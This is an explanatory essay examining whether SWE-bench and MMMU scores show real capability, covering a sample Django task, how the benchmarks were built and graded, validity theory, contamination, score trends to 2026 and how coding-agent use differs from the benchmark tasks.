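# Whether SWE-bench and MMMU measure real capability or narrow task skill

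## How SWE-bench and MMMU work

SWE-bench and MMMU are benchmarks for artificial intelligence models, meaning fixed sets of problems that are marked automatically. The problems in SWE-bench are bug reports and change requests from real software projects, and the model has to edit the project's code to fix the bug or make the change. MMMU, short for Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning, consists of college-level questions that combine text and pictures. Academic groups released both in late 2023, when the best model solved about 2% of the SWE-bench problems and answered somewhat more than half of the MMMU questions. By September 2026, the leading models scored 97% and 90% on later editions. AI companies have repeatedly quoted such scores when launching models, and many readers have taken them as evidence that a model can do software engineering or reason about images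 the way an expert does. Whether the scores support that conclusion depends a good deal on what a single problem involves.

### One SWE-bench task

Open-source software projects keep their code in public repositories, many of them on the website GitHub. A repository holds the current files and their earlier versions. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature files an issue, which is a written report on the project's public page. Someone with a fix then sends in a pull request, which contains a patch (a set of edits to the code) and often new tests. The project's maintainers review it and, if satisfied, merge it into the codebase.

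*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests language models on software issues that a merged pull request has already resolved. It restores the repository to its state just before the fix and gives the model the issue to solve.

A very small task of this kind comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, a ticket on Django's bug tracker, Grosse reported that Django would accept a username ending in a line break. Django checks each new username against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which should allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. The dollar sign marks the end of the text, but in Python it also matches just before a final line break, so "joe" followed by a line break is accepted. Grosse suggested replacing the markers at both ends of the pattern, using `\A` at the start and `\Z` at the end. During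 review, the developer who prepared the fix found that the old opening marker already worked, and changed only the closing one. In SWE-bench, the human fix that a project accepts is called the "gold patch". This one, which appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), changes two lines of one file, one for each of Django's two username checkers.

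The model starts with the issue text and the whole codebase from before the fix. It does not see the gold patch, the tests that came with it, or the pull request discussion. In the report, Grosse names the faulty module and proposes a solution, so the model has little to search for. For other issues, finding the code to change can be much of the work, since the average codebase in SWE-bench has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests.

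In the first experiments, Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to pick out files that looked relevant, pasted them into the prompt, and had the model write its patch in one go. Evaluators now use agents, which are models that work in repeated steps with tools. Agents run on software called a scaffold, which Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe as a framework that supplies a model with tools, structured prompts and a controlled environment in which it can open and edit files. Some scaffolds generate several candidate solutions and choose one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a simpler scaffold for its *SWE-bench Verified* results, in which the model issues a command or an edit, reads the output, and repeats until it is finished or has used up its budget. Epoch AI runs each task in a sealed-off Linux environment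 without network access and deletes the part of the project's history that came after the issue, because an agent could otherwise look up the human solution there.

The model's final output is a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. A program applies it to the old codebase and runs two groups of the project's own tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code and check the result. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes both groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch (the project's own fix) is applied, so they show whether the problem has been fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch is applied, and are meant to catch a repair that breaks something else.

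The test file for the Django task is public, and Debian's *test_validators.py* is a copy from a later release. It runs each username checker on a list of valid names and a list of invalid ones. One of the invalid names ends in a line break, and the test passes only if the checker rejects it. With the old pattern, the checker accepts it. The file also contains tests unrelated to usernames, such as one that checks that Django still rejects "godzilla" as too common a password. Editing the username pattern should not affect those tests.

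A patch that followed Grosse's suggestion exactly would differ from the gold patch but still pass the username tests, because they check which names are accepted, not how the pattern is written. A patch that fixed only one of the two checkers would fail. So would one that blocked the line break by banning every character except plain letters, since "jean-marc" is on the list of valid names. A patch resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes, with no partial credit, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

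### How the tasks were chosen

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and filtered them mostly with a program. The program kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. It then ran the tests with and without each fix, and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing or the software would not install or run. That left 2,294 tasks. Their gold patches edit an average of 33 lines across 1.7 files, so the Django example is well below average size. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and a median of 51 further tests check that existing functions still work.

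This selection involved hardly any human judgement, which made it easy to repeat on new repositories but also let in tasks that nobody could fairly be expected to solve. In 2024 OpenAI and the original team had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, drawn at random. Three developers independently rated each task on whether the issue text was clear enough to work from and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. The ratings ran from 0 to 3, and a 2 or 3 from any one developer was enough to remove the task. This rule eliminated 68.3% of them. From the rest, OpenAI included as many as it could of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour, then filled the set at random to reach 500.

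The result, SWE-bench Verified, superseded the original and became the version that companies usually quoted, often as just "SWE-bench". The review explains why scores on the full set and on Verified differ so much. With the same model and scaffold, OpenAI measured 16% on the full set and 33.2% on Verified. OpenAI's later audits still found many faulty tests among Verified's 500 problems.

### One MMMU question

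MMMU items are much shorter. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro*, a results page from a company that tests models, includes a history question of the MMMU type. The task is to choose which of four explanations best accounts for the overall trend in a picture: migration into Central Asia, disease spreading along the Silk Road, Mongol invasions, or famine after failed harvests. The wording doesn't identify the trend, the place or the dates, so a model (or a student) has to get these from the picture and then know enough history to choose among four causes that all sound possible.

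The model receives the text with the picture inserted at the right spot, along with instructions to think step by step and to finish with a line containing only the word "Answer" and a letter. A program looks for the letter and awards the point if it matches the answer key. The reasoning before that line isn't graded, so a model can earn the point with a lucky guess or miss it despite a good argument.

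*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains 11,550 questions with pictures, covering 30 subjects grouped into six fields: art and design, business, science, health and medicine, humanities and social science, and technology and engineering. The pictures are of 30 types, including charts, paintings, medical images, chemical structures and sheet music. About 94% of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest call for a short answer such as a number.

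More than 50 university students collected MMMU's questions from textbooks, lecture notes and websites, and wrote some themselves. The team excluded subjects that rarely depend on images, such as law and linguistics. It started with about 13,000 questions, then removed duplicates and roughly the easiest tenth of the remainder. Of the final set, 150 questions serve as worked examples for prompts, 900 form a validation set that developers can use to tune their settings, and 10,500 form the test set. Many published scores, however, are for the validation set. For example, the table that Yue and colleagues later extended with figures from the companies gives validation scores but no test scores for Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

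MMMU's scoring program uses pattern-matching to find a letter, a number or a concluding phrase in a long response. If it finds no valid answer to a multiple-choice question, it picks an option at random. If it can't read an answer to an open question, it marks the answer wrong. The overall score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, so fields with more questions count for more. Technology and engineering supplies 2,784 of the 10,500 test questions, while the humanities and social sciences supply 947. Choosing at random on every question scores 22.1% on the validation set.

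To compare models with humans, Yue and colleagues recruited 90 final-year college students, three in each subject, to answer the 900 validation questions. The students could consult their textbooks but not the internet. The lowest result was 76.2%, the middle one 82.6% and the highest 88.6%. These are the "human expert" figures that accompany many MMMU scores, although the experts were undergraduates working in their own major.

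### The scores from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, the best model on the original SWE-bench was Claude 2, which scored 1.96%. By August 2024, the leading agents had reached 20% on the full set, and GPT-4o had scored 33.2% on the new Verified subset. Scores kept rising quickly, then seemed to stall for a while. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which prompted it to examine the problems with the remaining tasks. It concluded that Verified no longer measured progress at the frontier, stopped reporting scores on it, and recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor.

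Scores rose again after the stall. A table that R&D World (2026) compiled in June from company documents lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% on Verified and Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5%. The highest score in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* ranking, dated 1 September 2026, is 97.00% for Claude Opus 5, or 485 of the 500 tasks. Vals AI's scores are useful for tracking progress over time because nearly all of them come from one minimal scaffold, which gives the model only a command line. With that scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.4%, GPT-5 69.0%, GPT-5.5 82.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 88.6%. Better scaffolds therefore cannot explain the rise from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude Opus 5, though they probably contributed to the earlier gains.

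MMMU scores began higher than SWE-bench scores and rose more slowly. GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model that could accept images, answered 55.7% of the test questions correctly in late 2023, and Google's Gemini Ultra reached 59%. GPT-4o scored 69.1% on the validation set the following year. The latest results are for MMMU-Pro, a stricter revision. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.64% and Claude Opus 5 second with 89.88%. Vals AI adds that the leaders have slightly overtaken the best human experts. The comparison is loose, because the human score of 88.6% comes from students who answered the original MMMU questions and did not take the revised test.

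Vals AI has since archived both rankings as saturated, meaning that the top scores are so close to the maximum that a new model has little room to stand out. Companies have also been moving away from SWE-bench. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) examined the reports for three of the newest models in October 2026. The reports for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon included no coding benchmarks from the SWE-bench family. The report for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 omitted Verified but still included three others: SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual, which extends the method to nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Multimodal, whose tasks include images or video. Even Pro may not stay in use, because a later OpenAI audit estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

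Google (2026) was still reporting MMMU-Pro in February. Neither MMMU nor MMMU-Pro is in the benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page from November, or in Google DeepMind's tables for the Gemini 4 models. These tables list newer tests instead, such as FrontierCode for programming and Chartography for reading charts.

### Terms for what a score measures

In testing theory, the ability a test is supposed to measure is called its construct. For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues refer to the skills and knowledge of experienced software engineers. For MMMU, the construct is expert-level understanding of text and images together. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. It depends on how the score is interpreted, so the same 97% could be good evidence that a model can repair small Python bugs but weak evidence that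 it can run a software project.

Construct underrepresentation, one of two threats to validity, means that a test leaves out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. Berndt and colleagues observe that an agent may write code that passes its tests but be unable to understand requirements, design a system or review other people's work, and a SWE-bench task reveals little about these skills. MMMU supplies the relevant picture and, for most questions, the possible answers, while a doctor or an engineer often starts with neither.

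The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores go up or down for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 Verified tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines. Some have tests that need a network connection, for example, so a correct patch could fail. MMMU's scoring picks a random option when an answer is unreadable, so a model can get a point without choosing an option.

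Contamination is one source of such variance, and perhaps the most awkward for these two benchmarks. It occurs when a model's training data includes test questions, their answers or close variants of either. The Django ticket, its fix and its tests are all on the kind of public websites where developers gather training text. To reduce this risk in MMMU, Yue and colleagues told the students collecting questions to prefer ones whose answers appeared separately, such as at the back of the book. That makes it less likely that the training data included a question and its answer together, but it doesn't rule it out.

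A high score therefore has several possible explanations. The model may have the broad ability, or it may only be skilled at this kind of item. Brand and Denain interpret SWE-bench Verified in roughly the second way. They would take a near-perfect score as strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python repositories on their own, but they are wary of generalising to software engineering as a whole. The model may also have seen the answers, and OpenAI came to believe that Verified scores increasingly reflected this. On MMMU, the model may understand images as an expert does, have good exam technique, or have met the textbook question in training. More than one explanation can apply at once, and how much each contributed cannot be determined from the percentage alone.

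## How a benchmark score is argued to show a capability

A score of 97% on a 500-task benchmark is the share of those tasks that the model solved. Concluding that the model can do software engineering requires further premises, and exam designers have a method for stating them. The method comes largely from Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, who treats the interpretation of a score as an argument with several steps. Each step needs its own evidence, and strong evidence for one step can't make up for a lack of evidence for another.

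Versions of the method differ in how many steps they divide the argument into. According to *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024), anyone who uses a standardised test score makes at least three inferences, which Kane calls scoring, generalization and extrapolation. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) lists a fourth from Kane's scheme, implication, and adopts a six-step version developed for tests of human language ability. Four steps are enough for SWE-bench and MMMU: the grading is correct, the score is stable, the items represent a wider domain, and success in that domain carries over to real work.

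### From one graded item to real work

A SWE-bench patch should pass only if it resolves the issue, and fail only if something is wrong with it. The Django username test checks for the reported bug well, but a patch that rejected a valid name missing from the test's list would still pass. On MMMU, the answer key has to be right and the scoring program has to identify the letter the model chose.

A score is stable if the model would get about the same result on a second run or on a new set of similar items. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) distinguishes random errors, which make results vary between runs and reduce a test's reliability, from systematic errors, which push scores in one direction and reduce its validity. A benchmark with systematic errors can therefore produce stable scores that are too high or too low.

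Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the statistics. A benchmark yields an observed error rate:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of items, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to item i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is 0 when they match and 1 when they don't. In SWE-bench, the project's tests replace the correct answer. The evaluator wants the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over every item the same source could have supplied. The observed error rate is a good estimate of R(f) if the items are independent of the model, drawn at random from a single source, and numerous enough.

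Training a model on the test items breaks the first condition. Both benchmarks have trouble meeting the second. SWE-bench's tasks were filtered from 12 popular projects, so at best the score generalises to similar fixes in those projects. Students chose MMMU's questions by hand from textbooks and websites, so it is hard to say what larger set the questions are a sample of. Sample size is less of a worry, at least for MMMU, which has 10,500 test questions.

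The third step generalizes from the items to the domain named in the claim, such as "software engineering". Freiesleben and Zezulka ask separately whether a result holds on other benchmarks in the domain and whether those benchmarks capture the domain at all. Evaluators can answer the first question by running the other benchmarks, but the second requires judgement about the problems, the data and the scoring rule.

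ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was for years the main measure of progress in image recognition. When other researchers rebuilt the dataset using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model classifies images better, but gives much weaker support to claims about how often a model will be right. Similarly, the rise on SWE-bench Verified from GPT-5's 69% to Claude Opus 5's 97% may be good evidence of improvement even if neither number is the success rate a software company would see.

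The setting also changes at the last step. A company that adopts a coding agent needs people to write the requests, review the patches and maintain the result, and none of these people took part in the benchmark. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that having good grounds for each of two inferences doesn't by itself give good grounds for running one after the other, which it writes as Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁). Suppose a benchmark shows that a model repairs most of its Python tasks, and a bank separately shows that its developers catch most of the faults in AI-written patches. The first result is about a bare model on public code, while the second is about a commercial product on the bank's own code, with people checking it, so both may be true without the first giving any support to the second.

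Reynolds also borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but every one also fits the made-up predicate "grue", which covers emeralds that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. These observations don't show which predicate is right, although the two lead to different predictions for the next emerald. The 485 tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved raise the same difficulty. Broad engineering ability, skill at this kind of repair and memory of the published fixes would explain them equally well, but these explanations lead to different predictions for a private codebase in another language. Adding more tasks from the same 12 repositories would do little to show which explanation is right.

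### Kinds of evidence

An evaluator needs evidence beyond the score to distinguish real capability from narrow task skill. Berndt and colleagues describe five kinds, all standard in the social sciences.

Face validity, the weakest kind of validity, means that the test looks reasonable to someone who knows the field. A working developer could say whether the Django ticket resembles the tickets they deal with, and a historian could do the same for MMMU's question about a trend in Central Asia.

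Content validity concerns coverage, and is the opposite of construct underrepresentation. To check it, an evaluator would list what software engineers do, or what experts do with images, and compare the list with the tasks. Coverage applies to grading as well. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that SWE-bench's tests come from one accepted pull request and so build in that developer's choices, such as which functions exist. A good repair designed along other lines may fail. (The authors all work at Tessl, a company that has built agent software of its own.)

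Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same ability. Models that do well on SWE-bench should also do well on fresh issues from private repositories, and models that do well on MMMU should do well on other picture-based exams that specialists trust. Ideally, researchers have already validated the measure used for comparison. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, point out that few AI benchmarks, if any, meet that standard, so two tests could agree because they share a fault.

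Discriminant validity means that scores don't track measures of something else too closely. If MMMU scores tracked scores on text-only exams exactly, the pictures would be adding nothing to the measurement. For SWE-bench, the score should reflect the model more than the scaffold around it. Gorinova and colleagues think coding benchmarks fail this test because a single pass rate can't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

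Using results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that a reasoning test and a knowledge test often ranked models as similarly as two reasoning tests did. They also found that BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, was mislabelled, because its accuracy scores followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues left out multi-step tasks, so they have no direct result for SWE-bench. They also didn't correct for a general ability that may raise a model's scores on every test. If such an ability exists, the tests' failure to separate reasoning from knowledge would be partly due to the models.

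Predictive validity, the extent to which scores predict outcomes outside the test, comes closest to what most users want to know. For SWE-bench, the outcome could be the share of a model's patches that maintainers merge, or how often they later have to revert a merged patch. For MMMU's medical questions, it could be how often a model's reading of a scan matches the eventual diagnosis.

### What the designers argue

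Jimenez and colleagues base their case for SWE-bench on realism. Earlier coding tests such as HumanEval mostly used self-contained problems that could be solved in a few lines of code. SWE-bench tasks come from real user reports on large codebases, and the researchers write that solving them requires an experienced engineer's skills and knowledge. They call the benchmark "a faithful mirror of real world coding environments" and describe progress on it as a step towards models that are more practical, intelligent and autonomous.

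This is good evidence of face validity, and it covers part of the third step, since the tasks are at least a part of the domain. It is weaker evidence that this part is large or typical. Professional software work also includes tasks that never begin with a clear written issue, and Jimenez and colleagues chose popular projects partly because these tend to be better maintained and tested. The word "requires" also implies that the model had no easier way to pass, such as remembering the published fix. A solved task shows an engineer's skill only if that is true. The designers foresaw this problem and proposed adding issues written after a model's training date.

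The SWE-bench paper says that passing the tests does not guarantee reliable code, because the models' solutions were often less thorough, efficient or readable than human ones. The early models tended to solve the exact problem with little regard for the style of the codebase, while many human fixes also improved its structure and prevented later problems. The pass rate does not measure these differences. The realism argument therefore supports the choice of tasks much better than it supports the inference that a model that passes the tests can do the job.

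Yue and colleagues justify MMMU's design using a scale of artificial general intelligence (AGI) proposed by Morris and colleagues. On this scale, "Expert AGI" means performing at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a broad range of tasks. They reason that college exams are a natural place to start because the definition compares machines with skilled adults, and colleges use exams to assess people who have specialised. The scale requires both breadth and depth. MMMU is meant to provide breadth with 30 subjects and 183 subfields, and depth with questions that call for tools such as the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies.

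"MMMU: A Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark for Expert AGI" argues that strong performance on MMMU should be necessary for an Expert AGI but isn't sufficient, because no one has established which score corresponds to the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and such a system would face tasks other than exams.

The claim is that if a system is an Expert AGI, it will score highly. A low score is therefore evidence against expert ability, but a high score only fails to rule it out. GPT-4V's score of 55.7% in 2023 supported the conclusion that the model was not yet at expert level. Scores around 90% on the revised test support very little, because a system that is merely good at exams would also reach them. Concluding from a low score that a system lacks expert ability also depends on correct grading, since a wrong answer key would lower a true expert's score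 too.

Yue and colleagues offer some evidence about which skills the questions require. They examined 150 of GPT-4V's wrong answers and attributed 35% to misreading the picture, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. MMMU is supposed to test perception, knowledge and reasoning, so a weakness in any of them can evidently cost a model points. The analysis doesn't show that the model used the same skills to reach its right answers, which earned the score. The fourth step, from exams to professional work, remains an assumption.

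### What current coding benchmarks say they measure

Both teams said what they wanted to measure. To see how common that is, Berndt and colleagues examined nine coding benchmarks from the reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Three are related to SWE-bench: SWE-bench Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal. The other six are DeepSWE, FrontierCode, FrontierSWE, SWE-Atlas, Terminal-Bench and Vibe Code Bench, whose tasks range from answering questions about a codebase to building a web application. One researcher read the publication that introduced each benchmark, with a language model assisting in the analysis, and noted what the benchmark was said to measure and which metrics it used.

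The researchers set FrontierSWE aside because its launch post contained too little information. Of the remaining eight benchmarks, only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual had a stated construct. For the rest, the researchers had to infer one from the description of the tasks. They labelled SWE-bench Pro "software development capability" because its designers say it captures the complexity and diversity of real-world software development. They gave SWE-bench Multimodal a much narrower label, "bug fixing capability".

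Seven of the eight benchmarks report a pass rate, and DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and the three SWE-bench relatives report only that. FrontierCode adds a weighted score for qualities such as good tests and respect for the project's conventions. That score drops to zero if the patch fails any essential criterion. SWE-Atlas also uses lists of criteria to check its test-writing and refactoring tasks (refactoring is reorganising code without changing what it does). Vibe Code Bench, which has no conventional pass rate, uses an automated browser to try out the finished web application and counts a sequence of actions as successful if at least 90% of its steps work.

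The researchers also checked what each benchmark records about its tasks, since these details help an evaluator see whether something other than ability affects the score. They left FrontierCode out of this check because its tasks aren't public. Of the other seven benchmarks, six record the repository each task comes from, four record the programming language, and only two record any measure of difficulty.

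Berndt and colleagues found threats to validity, but they did not show that any benchmark is invalid. They also did not audit designers' own checks, so designers may have validated a benchmark without reporting it. They would accept broader claims about capability given evidence that several indicators behave like measures of one ability, that scores predict related outcomes, and that scores are stable. The study is small, and they call it preliminary, but it shows that someone reading one of these pass rates will usually have to guess which ability it represents.

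*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a larger review, found similar gaps but a better record on definitions. In it, 29 experts assessed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78.2% defined what they were measuring, although nearly half of those definitions were contested. The difference from Berndt's two out of eight may be partly due to what each team accepted as a definition. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, so SWE-bench is unusually realistic, though that leaves other questions about it open.

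### AI evaluation as social science

Psychologists and political scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or ideology. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these fields' methods into the debate about fair algorithms. One of its examples is teacher effectiveness, which many American school districts estimate from changes in pupils' test scores, assuming that the scores reflect the teacher's work. Jacobs and Wallach argue that much of the harm done by such systems begins when people forget the assumption and treat the stand-in as the thing itself. A SWE-bench pass rate is likewise a stand-in for software engineering ability.

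Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the idea to generative AI and distinguish four levels: the background concept, which covers everything people mean by the term; the systematized concept, which is an explicit definition; the instruments that measure it; and the resulting measurements. For SWE-bench, the background concept is software engineering in the ordinary sense, the instruments are the tasks and tests, and the measurement is the 97%. A systematized concept would specify, for example, whether software engineering includes clarifying a vague request.

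They argue that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third. The disagreement about what the ability consists of then moves into the choice of tasks and scoring rules, where only specialists can follow it. With a written definition, software maintainers or doctors could say what is missing without understanding the test code.

Wallach and colleagues answer several objections they have heard in conversation. They agree that changing the field would take a lot of work, but say that any other way of fixing evaluation would too. Another objection is that current evaluations are flawed but more or less work, and everyone uses them. They respond that this is no longer good enough now that people are deploying AI in more and more real-world settings. ImageNet, for example, had many faults but still ranked models roughly correctly, which was most of what its users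 needed. A rough measure can be adequate for tracking progress but not for deciding whether a model is ready for a particular job.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) accepts the general approach but argues that it will help only if researchers apply the formal models of measurement theory to actual benchmark results.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Kane's method helps to check what follows from a score but offers little help in defining a capability such as reasoning. Freiesleben prefers an older idea from the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who defined an ability by its place in a network of relations to other abilities and to observable tasks. In the leading theory of human abilities, for instance, reasoning is made up of narrower tasks such as continuing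 a number sequence, and it correlates with working memory. A network for software engineering would specify how strongly bug fixing should correlate with design and code review.

People read model scores much as they read human ones. An employer who sees a candidate fix a tricky bug will reasonably expect some competence at related work, because the employer has seen the two go together in other people. A bug-fixing test can't show whether they also go together in language models. Freiesleben admits that the way abilities are related in humans may not fit models, but would start from it because readers will take a word like "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. Reynolds replies that even a well-founded capability claim wouldn't show how a model performs in practice, where it is one part of a product and people have to catch its mistakes.

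### Why errors in both directions matter

According to Desai and colleagues, benchmark scores influence decisions about adoption, research priorities and regulation. SWE-bench has also had a direct role in safety assessment. When OpenAI introduced the Verified subset in 2024, its safety framework treated the ability to complete software engineering tasks autonomously as a key part of the "medium" risk level for model autonomy. OpenAI said it cleaned up the benchmark partly because impossible tasks were making models look less capable than they were.

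A score that overstates a model's ability misleads the people who rely on the model. A company might let an agent change important software with too little review, or a clinic might trust a model's reading of a scan because the model did well on an exam. Reynolds gives a legal example in which vendors advertised research tools as free of hallucinations (made-up or false statements) because of their design, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

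Faulty tests that reject working patches, or a poor scaffold, can make a score too low. A developer may then conclude that a model can't do something dangerous when it can, and release it with weaker safeguards. An inflated score can lead a developer to restrict a harmless model or use scarce testing time on it.

To show that a model has a capability, an evaluator has to rule out easier ways of getting the score, such as leaked answers and weak tests. To show that a model lacks it, the evaluator has to establish that a capable model would have done well under the same conditions, which requires fair grading and a good scaffold. Wallach and colleagues would require stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. A team that picks the wrong coding assistant because of a misleading score can switch, but a developer that wrongly judges a model too weak to be dangerous may discover the mistake only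 after releasing it.

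## Which software work the SWE-bench tasks cover

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 Python projects. Brand and Denain analysed the set for Epoch AI in June 2025 and found that nearly half the tasks came from Django, a web framework. Over 80% came from five projects: Django, the algebra system SymPy, the documentation tool Sphinx, the plotting library Matplotlib and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The five smallest contributors supplied about 8%. All 12 projects are libraries or tools that other programmers install, so the set contains no phone apps, games or internal company systems. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

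Brand and Denain classify 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring. Most of the tasks are also small. Developers who reviewed them for OpenAI estimated how long each would take an experienced engineer who knew the codebase. They estimated under 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three of the 500. The human-written fixes average 5 changed lines in the quickest group, 14 in the next and 50 in the group rated at one to four hours, so Django's two-line username fix is fairly typical of the quickest group.

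The time estimates may be too low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had engineers fix six of the tasks. Four were estimated to take under 15 minutes each, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the estimates for the whole set, and nobody recorded how well the engineers knew the code. However, the line counts, which aren't estimates, also suggest that most of the tasks are small.

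### How the selection rules favour small repairs

SWE-bench's emphasis on small fixes was unintended. Jimenez and colleagues had a good reason for each filter they applied, but each one also removes certain kinds of work.

SWE-bench includes only changes linked to an issue, so it excludes work that began as a conversation between maintainers or as part of a long-term plan. Each change must also make at least one failing test pass. This excludes nearly all pure refactoring, because refactoring isn't supposed to change what the code does. Jimenez and colleagues also dropped tasks whose tests call a function or class introduced by the human fix, which is fair because a model can't predict the name the developer chose. But this removes many new features, since they often consist largely of new functions.

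OpenAI's human review shifted the sample further toward short tasks. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks they examined because the issue text was too vague. About 22% of the reviewed tasks were estimated to take over an hour, compared with 9% (45 tasks) in Verified, even though OpenAI kept as many of the long ones as it could. Presumably, larger changes are more likely to have incomplete descriptions or tests that depend on unstated details. OpenAI also checked whether it had simply made the benchmark easier. Scores rose within each difficulty band as well as overall, as expected if the review had removed broken tasks and not just hard ones.

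The filters also explain much of Django's large share of the tasks. Django accounted for 18% of the pull requests at the start and 25% after the first round of filtering, then 37% of the tasks in the original benchmark and nearly half of those in Verified. Matplotlib began with almost as many pull requests as Django (16,545 against 16,914) but has 184 tasks in the original benchmark against Django's 850. The method seems to favour projects whose contributors link each change to a ticket and add a test that runs reliably.

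### What people ask coding agents to do

Two recent collections of real coding-agent sessions show that much everyday use falls outside the SWE-bench sample. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents. The most common request identified was for help understanding existing code, at 18.2% of prompts. Version-control chores made up 12.6%, and writing new code and debugging each made up 12.1%. Almost a third of the prompts fitted none of the categories. In a quarter of the sessions, the human wrote all the code that went into the project and used the agent for other things.

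In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) analysed about 14,000 messages to coding agents from 4,782 sessions in the products of JetBrains, a company that makes code editors. Bug fixes made up 25.9% of the messages and new features 18.9%. The same two categories make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the successor that OpenAI recommended. The other JetBrains messages included requests to explain code, answer general programming questions, plan a change, review one or run something. About a third of the sessions had three or more messages, and users often moved from one kind of request to another in these sessions.

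These percentages are rough. Both teams used language models to sort the messages, and when Slinko and colleagues compared three models on the same sessions, any two agreed on about 76% of labels. The ranking also depends on the categories. Baumann and colleagues found that understanding code was the most common category in SWE-chat, but when Slinko and colleagues applied their own categories to longer sessions from that collection, running commands and planning were the most common. Message counts also don't measure the amount of work, since one request to fix a bug can take an agent longer than ten questions. Still, under either scheme, a benchmark consisting almost entirely of repairs and new features omits much of what people use these agents for. Slinko and colleagues conclude that no single mix of tasks is realistic for everyone, and that benchmark designers should name the users they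 have in mind and match the tasks to them.

### Shorter requests and requests in stages

Real requests also contain less information than SWE-bench issues. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the opening requests of 718 SWE-chat sessions with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and Pro, and recorded which types of information each one contained. For a bug, the types were the failure itself, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the failure, the software environment and anything else. In 88% of the real requests, the user gave only the problem, or the problem and a minor extra such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions contained so little.

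To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues cut down the descriptions of 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests and rewrote them in a casual style. They left the code and the hidden tests unchanged. All seven models they tried did worse, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The average drop was 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests.

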